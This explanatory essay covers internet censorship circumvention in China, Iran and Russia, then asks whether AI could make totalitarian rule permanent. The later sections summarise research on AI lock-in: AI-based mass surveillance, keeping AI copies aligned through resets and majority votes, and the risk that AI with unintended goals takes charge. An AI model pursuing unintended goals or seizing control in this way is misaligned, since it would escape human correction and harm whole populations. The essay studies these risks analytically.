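The VPN then gave them access to everything else China blocked. New Twitter sign-ups from China jumped by more than 600% that day. Nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, but within a day the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. More people also read blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". They estimate that 8 to 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram, although that depends on a guess about how many users tag their location. The block still partly worked, because nearly half of Instagram's users in China gave up the app.

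Instagram's users wanted to keep an existing habit, while most of Chen and Yang's students would have had to form a new one. A crisis can also make people want blocked information. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found that people who got around the firewall for news of the epidemic also read about unrelated, long-censored subjects.

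A government can sometimes block a popular site without giving people a reason to get a VPN. On 20 July 2026, the Iranian sports site Football 360 became unreachable minutes before a live broadcast. Filterwatch reports that Iran's national registry had suspended the site's web address, so people could not reach it with a VPN either. This works only on sites that use an Iranian web address, so Iran could not have done it to Instagram.

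### Use, prices and penalties in Iran and Russia

In Iran, using a circumvention tool is normal. Filterwatch reports that in a poll by the Iranian Students Polling Agency in June 2026, 74.4% of internet users said they used one, compared with 78.6% a year earlier. The fall may not be meaningful, because the agency did the first poll by phone for a business association and the second face to face for the communications ministry. Some people may not have wanted to tell an interviewer working for the ministry that they used a VPN. Interviews with Iranian gamers in *Digital Iran Reloaded* (2025) suggest that most of them do not see using a VPN as a political act, since almost everyone needs one at some point.

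Iranians want the tools, but they often can't get one that works when they most need it. ASL19, a group that helps Iranians get round censorship, and the research organisation Gazzetta surveyed 900 people two to six weeks after the June 2025 shutdown. Gazzetta's *Resilience runs through people* reports that only about one in eight of those with a high need used a tool effectively. Some didn't know such tools existed, some knew but never tried to set one up, and others got one running but found that it didn't do what they needed. About 57% of the need for news was met, but only 38% of the need to contact family and 39% of the need to work or handle money.

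People mostly learned from one another. 40% said they had heard about a tool from a friend, and hardly anyone used written instructions. Of those who knew about the tools, 76% had helped somebody else use one. Those who did the hands-on technical work were more often young, well-off and male, so women and poorer users were less likely to have the skills to restore their own connections.

The survey reached people through a bot on Telegram, which Iran blocks, so most respondents had probably already bypassed the filter. Gazzetta warned that a later sample, recruited through Telegram and VPN advertisements, was "likely more tech-savvy" than Iranians in general, and 89% of its respondents were men (Gazzetta's *What Iranians told us after the blackout*). The one-in-eight figure is therefore probably too high for the whole population. Gazzetta's claim that tens of millions of Iranians helped others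 is also weakly supported, because people who answer such a survey are more likely than most to have helped others.

The Star's *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026) reports that the well-known tool Psiphon had fewer than 100,000 users in Iran in March, during the stricter wartime shutdown, down from as many as six million a day. It also reports that only the most technically skilled could connect.

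More Iranians are also paying for access. In the 2025 poll, 15% of users had a paid tool. Based on spending figures for 2026, about 30% now appear to pay something. About 6% spend more than a million tomans a month (about $5.30), which a minimum-wage worker earns in roughly 11 hours.

The penalties depend on what people do once they are connected. In July 2026 Iran's intelligence ministry published a list of "hostile" media and online personalities, and anyone who sends them videos or information can go to prison for five to ten years. *What Digital Isolation and Censorship Evasion Look Like In Wartime Iran* (Scherling, 2026) cites reports that security forces were checking people's phones.

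According to Levada Center polling, roughly a third of Russians used VPNs in 2025. Since September of that year, courts have been able to fine people for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content. Even so, Telegram's audience on Android phones grew while the authorities were blocking it. The blocking may have had gaps, but many Russians probably used VPNs to get around it, as many Instagram users did in China.

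### Who pays for free tools

Copying a circumvention program costs almost nothing, but carrying its users' traffic costs money. The Open Technology Fund needed $10 million for the surge in Iranian users, or about 57 cents for each extra user. Most of that money comes from one government. Maréchal (2018), in *Use Signal, use Tor?*, studied the organisations behind several such tools and focused on developers who make their living from this work, unlike the early cypherpunks, who mostly worked unpaid.

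The US government paid for about a third of the Tor Project's budget in the year to mid-2024, down from more than half two years earlier. Signal received about $3 million from the Open Technology Fund in its early years, and later got a far larger loan from Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp. Signal now asks its users for donations.

In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the Open Technology Fund's grant of about $43 million a year. The fund sued, and the government reversed the decision within weeks. If the cancellation had stood, many of the people in Iran, Russia and China who depend on these tools could have lost them. Relays run by volunteers, such as those for Snowflake and Conduit, spread the cost, but paid staff still have to update the software when censors change their methods.

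American money can also make the tools look suspect. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't* describes a US campaign in 2026 that combined circumvention tools and Starlink access with air strikes on equipment linked to Iranian censorship. That makes it easier for the Iranian government to portray users as helping an enemy. Many respondents to the 2025 survey, though, thought that Iran's own security agencies might control some tools or that free VPNs might be traps, and more than half of the most successful users had serious privacy worries.

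### Whether communication brings political change

Getting people online does not necessarily turn them against their government. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could watch West German television with those around Dresden, where the signal was too weak. The viewers were more satisfied with the Communist regime, apparently because the programmes made life more bearable.

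Communication seems to matter more when people are already angry and need to find one another. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the social network VK during Russia's protests of 2011 and 2012. VK had spread first in cities that happened to have sent more students to its founder's university while he was there, which let the economists separate its effect from that of local politics. A 10% increase in VK users raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK also increased support for the government, so it probably increased protest by helping people coordinate rather than by turning many against the government. A messaging app that works between neighbours may therefore matter more to a protest than access to foreign newspapers.

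Governments use the same networks to find people. Anita Gohdes, a political scientist, found that the Syrian government's killings were more targeted where people had good internet access and more indiscriminate where the government had cut it off. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright found that dictatorships that relied more on digital repression faced a lower risk of protest. But such governments often repress people in other ways too, so it is hard to separate the effects of digital repression from the rest.

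Mass movements succeed less often than they used to. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth counts campaigns to remove a government or win independence, and found that about 65% of nonviolent ones succeeded in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Digital surveillance may be part of the reason, but there are other explanations. The average campaign's largest protest drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have relied more on marches and less on strikes, and more of them have had violent fringes. Governments have also learned from one another how to resist such movements, and some of the weakest governments had already fallen.

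Social media may have contributed to this decline by making it easy to gather a crowd without first building an organisation that can negotiate or keep a strike going. If surveillance were the main cause, movements would do worst where it is strongest. Two recent successes fit that pattern, since neither government had anything like China's system. Bangladesh cut off the internet for several days during student protests in July 2024, but Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled on 5 August after the army declined to enforce a curfew. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, which helped set off protests, and its prime minister resigned five days after the block. But two cases are too few to show that surveillance is the main cause, and in Bangladesh the army's refusal probably mattered more than protesters' use of VPNs.

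### What tools can do without toppling a government

Engineers can reply that the tools don't have to bring down a government to be useful. Filter Watch (2025) credits a mix of tools and lessons from earlier shutdowns with keeping millions of Iranians online in June 2025, although connections were often too slow for anything but text. A text message is enough to tell a relative abroad that someone is alive. During the 2026 war, an Iranian woman in the United States told Scherling that her brother had bought an expensive phone package so he could call for a few minutes every few days.

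The number of users a tool needs depends on its purpose. Organising a national strike takes a large share of the population, but one person with a working connection can send out videos filmed by hundreds of others. The low interest that Chen and Yang found is therefore a serious obstacle to changing a country's opinions, but matters much less for preserving evidence. Iran's government appears to take this use seriously, since it imposes heavy penalties for sending videos to foreign media.

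Evidence can remain useful for years. In 2013 a Syrian military photographer known as Caesar smuggled tens of thousands of pictures out of the country, many of people who had died in the government's prisons. A German court used them in the trial of Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, and sentenced him to life in prison in 2022, almost three years before Bashar al-Assad's government fell. Caesar's files were on storage devices, which people can sometimes use to get evidence out even when every circumvention tool has failed.

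There is less evidence that tools preserve people's ability to organise later. Gazzetta's *Coming in June* argues that the friends, relatives and phone shops that pass on tools are harder to disrupt than the tools themselves, and that these networks re-form after each crackdown. People who set up relatives' phones in June 2025 would have known what to try when the next shutdown came in January. But nobody has shown that such networks later turn into political organisations, and the police can use a seized phone to find out whom its owner has helped.

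## Whether such control could last

Saving evidence for a future court makes sense only if the regime will fall one day. So far, such regimes have usually fallen or become less violent. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for under four years. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. North Korea is the main exception. Anyone who argues that AI could make such control last has to explain why it would break this pattern.

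### Why past totalitarian states softened

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed this question before modern AI existed, in the book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. War destroyed Nazi Germany, but nobody conquered the Soviet Union or China. Those two regimes softened because new leaders wanted something different, so Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity".

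A totalitarian state finds it hard to produce loyal successors while freer countries exist. To keep up with its rivals, it has to let future leaders learn about the outside world, and some lose faith in the system when they see that people live better there. The Cato Institute makes a similar point about ordinary citizens, arguing that the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

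Caplan fears that a regime could escape this dilemma in two ways. Technology might solve the succession problem, for example if the regime used genetic tests to keep likely sceptics out of power, a possibility he raises again in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. Alternatively, a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. He worries that exaggerated fears of other disasters could persuade countries to unite under one government, which could then turn totalitarian.

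North Korea fits this theory badly. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, but he has kept the country about as closed as his father did. Caplan's main evidence is two large countries that softened, too few to show how often foreign influence changes a successor's mind.

### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain in detail how AI could remove these weaknesses. They argue that an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. Such an institution could pursue a dictator's goals, but it could also enforce a ban on certain weapons or a rule that governments must hold elections.

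Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It also assumes that the institution dominates the world, for instance because most of the economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

The institution has to record its goals in enough detail to settle cases nobody foresaw. Scriptures and constitutions do this badly because later readers can't ask the writers what they meant. An AI could spend a long time discussing hypothetical cases with the founders. The institution could then store a copy of that AI and run it centuries later to rule on a new question.

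Stored data decays, so the institution would keep several copies and let the majority correct the rest. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance, p, of flipping between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a probability of:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the chance of losing them all is about 0.001%, and with 11 it is less than one in a billion. Keeping copies on different continents protects them from fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

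Perfect records are useless if the AI that acts on them pursues other goals. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that already dominated the world would face an easier version of this problem, because it would need AI only about as capable as a person and could test it slowly while banning any competing AI. If alignment still proved too hard, they expect AI with unintended goals would probably end up in charge, which wouldn't free the population either.

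Even a loyal AI might change as it learned about the world. The institution could often reset its AIs to a tested state, and have fresh copies supervise those that needed to keep learning. For an important decision, it could run many copies of the original, brief each one differently and follow the majority. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of thought that kept destabilizing the AIs, or stop technological and social change altogether.

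The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, an AI as capable as a person would watch each human full time. The paper gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for roughly as much computing as a human brain does. That comes to $88,000 per person per year, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, around six times the world's yearly output. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the cost would be between $2 trillion and $120 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

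"AGI and Lock-in" presents its claims about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid. Its claims about alignment and drift are more tentative, because it can't rule out every possible cause of drift. Its most confident claim is that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by remaining static.

### The odds of lasting a century or a thousand years

A regime can ruin many lives without lasting a million years. If it has a constant chance h of ending in any given year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)ᵗ.

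| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year would last 50 years on average, compared with the roughly 74 years of Communist rule in Russia. If technology cut that chance to 0.1%, the regime would probably last a century but not a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of falling of about one in 1.4 million.

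The yearly chance of ending could fall over time, however. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could begin with enough security to last a few decades and add more later. Suppose the chance of ending starts at 2% a year and halves every 20 years. The regime then has a 67% chance of surviving the first 20 years, a 55% chance of surviving 40 and a 45% chance of never ending. If it does end, the chance that it does so in the first 40 years is more than 80%.

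### Whether permanent tyranny is bound to happen

*Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the argument that tyranny must win eventually. Those who make this argument say that once surveillance makes revolt impossible, dictatorship will be an "absorbing state", one that a free society can enter but never leave. If the chance of entering such a state were 1% per century, the chance of having entered it would be 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000.

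The conclusion changes completely if people can get out. Suppose a free world has a 1% chance per century of falling under control, and a controlled world has a 10% chance per century of escaping. In the long run, entries and exits balance, so the share of time under control, x, satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1% = x × 10%, which gives x = 1/11, or about 9%

Even 9% is hardly reassuring, because each period of control would still last a thousand years on average. If the chance of escape were 1% per century, the share would be 50%, and at 0.1% it would be 91%. Permanent tyranny is nearly certain only if the chance of escape is zero or falls towards zero fast enough, as it does in the regime whose risk keeps halving.

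The chance of falling under control in a given century also must not shrink too quickly. If it started at 1% and halved every century, the total chance of it ever happening would be only about 2%.

Finnveden and colleagues make a related argument that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But some of their stable states are good. If a permanently secure democracy were three times as likely to arise in any century as a permanent tyranny, the chance of ending up with tyranny would be one in four.

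### Which obstacles AI would remove

The LessWrong post argues that cruel governments have often improved without a revolution. Robespierre's own colleagues deposed him less than a year into the Terror, and Gorbachev chose to open up the Soviet Union. Commenters reply that Stalin and Mao were extreme cases, so any successor was likely to be milder. But Stalin was a successor too, and his rule became harsher over time. New rulers often change things for better or worse, and an AI that enforced a dead ruler's policy would prevent both.

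Keeping the ruler alive would achieve much less. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. That fits Svolik's finding that coups remove many dictators.

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove many of the people who stage coups. But the ruler's inner circle would still have to settle whose goals the AI should follow, and they might fight hard over a decision that nobody could later reverse. A rival could try to steal the ruler's power to change the AI's goals, but if the ruler gave up that power, nobody could correct a mistake.

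AI would protect a regime from foreign rivals only if it gave that regime a large lead, because otherwise the rivals would have AI too. 80,000 Hours argues that other countries would have strong reasons to stop a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus, a researcher on the same risk, doubts they could be relied on to do so. History gives that doubt some support, since the United Nations let the Khmer Rouge government keep Cambodia's seat after Vietnam overthrew it in 1979. Countries might also give up their independence by agreement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with different values could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise between them and give it the military power to do so.

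AI workers might spare a dictatorship the economic stagnation that weakened the Soviet Union. But stopping all change, the surest defence against drifting goals, would bring stagnation back, and only a regime without serious rivals could safely accept that. If the regime's economy did not grow, a rival that started out equally rich and grew by 2% a year would be about seven times as rich as the regime after a century.

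Majority votes among copies of an AI protect against random drift, but not against a flaw they all share. If a new argument persuades one copy to abandon the founders' goals, it may persuade the others too. A newly activated copy also needs a briefing on what has happened since its creation, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the copy's decision. Giving the copies different briefings helps, but it may not remove a bias that all the briefings share.

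Unforeseen shocks are the hardest to assess. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently destroying civilisation. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster in a million years is 63%. They think an AI civilisation would survive most of them, since it would not need crops and could store enough energy to last for years without sunlight. But it could prepare only for dangers it had imagined, and if one type of AI ran everything, a single hidden weakness could affect the whole system.

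### How likely writers think it is

Caplan admits that guesswork went into his 5% estimate for a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least as long. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the figures he gives under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and people keep reproductive freedom | 3% |
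| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

By these figures, a single world state is 250 times as dangerous as a world that keeps its present number of countries. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. In a later post on Econlib, he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

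80,000 Hours reaches its estimate for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It puts a 25% chance on technology making lasting control possible, a 25% chance on a leader or group then trying to use it, and a 5% chance on the attempt succeeding:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%, or about 1 in 320

The middle figure looks low because the world has many autocracies. If ten rulers had the technology and each had an independent 10% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be 65%. Using 65% raises the result to only 0.8%. The answer depends much more on the 5% chance of success. Doubling all three guesses gives 2.5%, and halving them gives 0.04%.

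An earlier version of the calculation put the risk at about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10% chance that AI gives someone a decisive edge, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets it first and a 1% chance that the state makes its rule permanent. Althaus thought the risk of a totalitarian regime controlling a significant part of humanity's future was considerably higher. 80,000 Hours said it had updated the article after feedback, and the published risk is now about a hundred times as high. Such a large change shows how little evidence supports any of these numbers.

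Caplan's 5% and the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours are estimates of different things, although they look close when Caplan's is spread evenly over ten centuries, which gives about 0.5% per century. Caplan counts only a world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. In an older profile, 80,000 Hours called Caplan's figure much too high, but described it as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, a stricter condition than his.

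Neither estimate covers every way a few people could gain lasting power. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes the broader risk that AI leaves a small group making all the important decisions, even if elections continue. 80,000 Hours ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, though it lists reasons power might stay spread out, such as strong competition between AI companies.

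### Whether engineers would still matter

AI capable of running a permanent regime would, by assumption, be at least as good at engineering as people are. The regime could have far more AI engineers than there were human engineers, and they could fix a flaw soon after anyone exploited it. A dissident's program for exploiting the flaw would still be free to copy, but it might stop working before many people had downloaded it.

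Even so, an attack could succeed. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about holding off opponents, because a hack might do worldwide damage under a centralised government but not in a divided world. Suppose 10,000 independent engineers remained, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of bringing the regime down. Together they would have about a 0.1% chance per year, or 63% over a thousand years. If the regime cut their number to 100 by restricting training and private computers, the thousand-year chance would drop to about 1%. A regime that planned for centuries would therefore have a strong reason to stop people from becoming engineers.

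Engineers have much more influence before control is complete, while the ruler still needs people to build and test the AI and other countries can still help those who refuse. If engineers raised the yearly risk of ending by half for the first 40 years in the regime where that risk starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, the regime's chance of lasting forever would fall from 45% to 33%. If they instead raised the risk by half in every year after the first 40, the chance would fall only to 40%.

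Early work on such a system may look harmless or even useful, since free countries need AI that reliably follows instructions, and so does a dictator who wants to rule after death. Finnveden and colleagues suggest separating these uses by making an institution resist every change except a few that its founders approved, such as the results of a vote. Engineers could, for example, design military AI that stops working unless an elected legislature regularly renews its authority. They would have to do this while the legislature could still insist on it, because a ruler who already had a loyal AI army would have no reason to agree.
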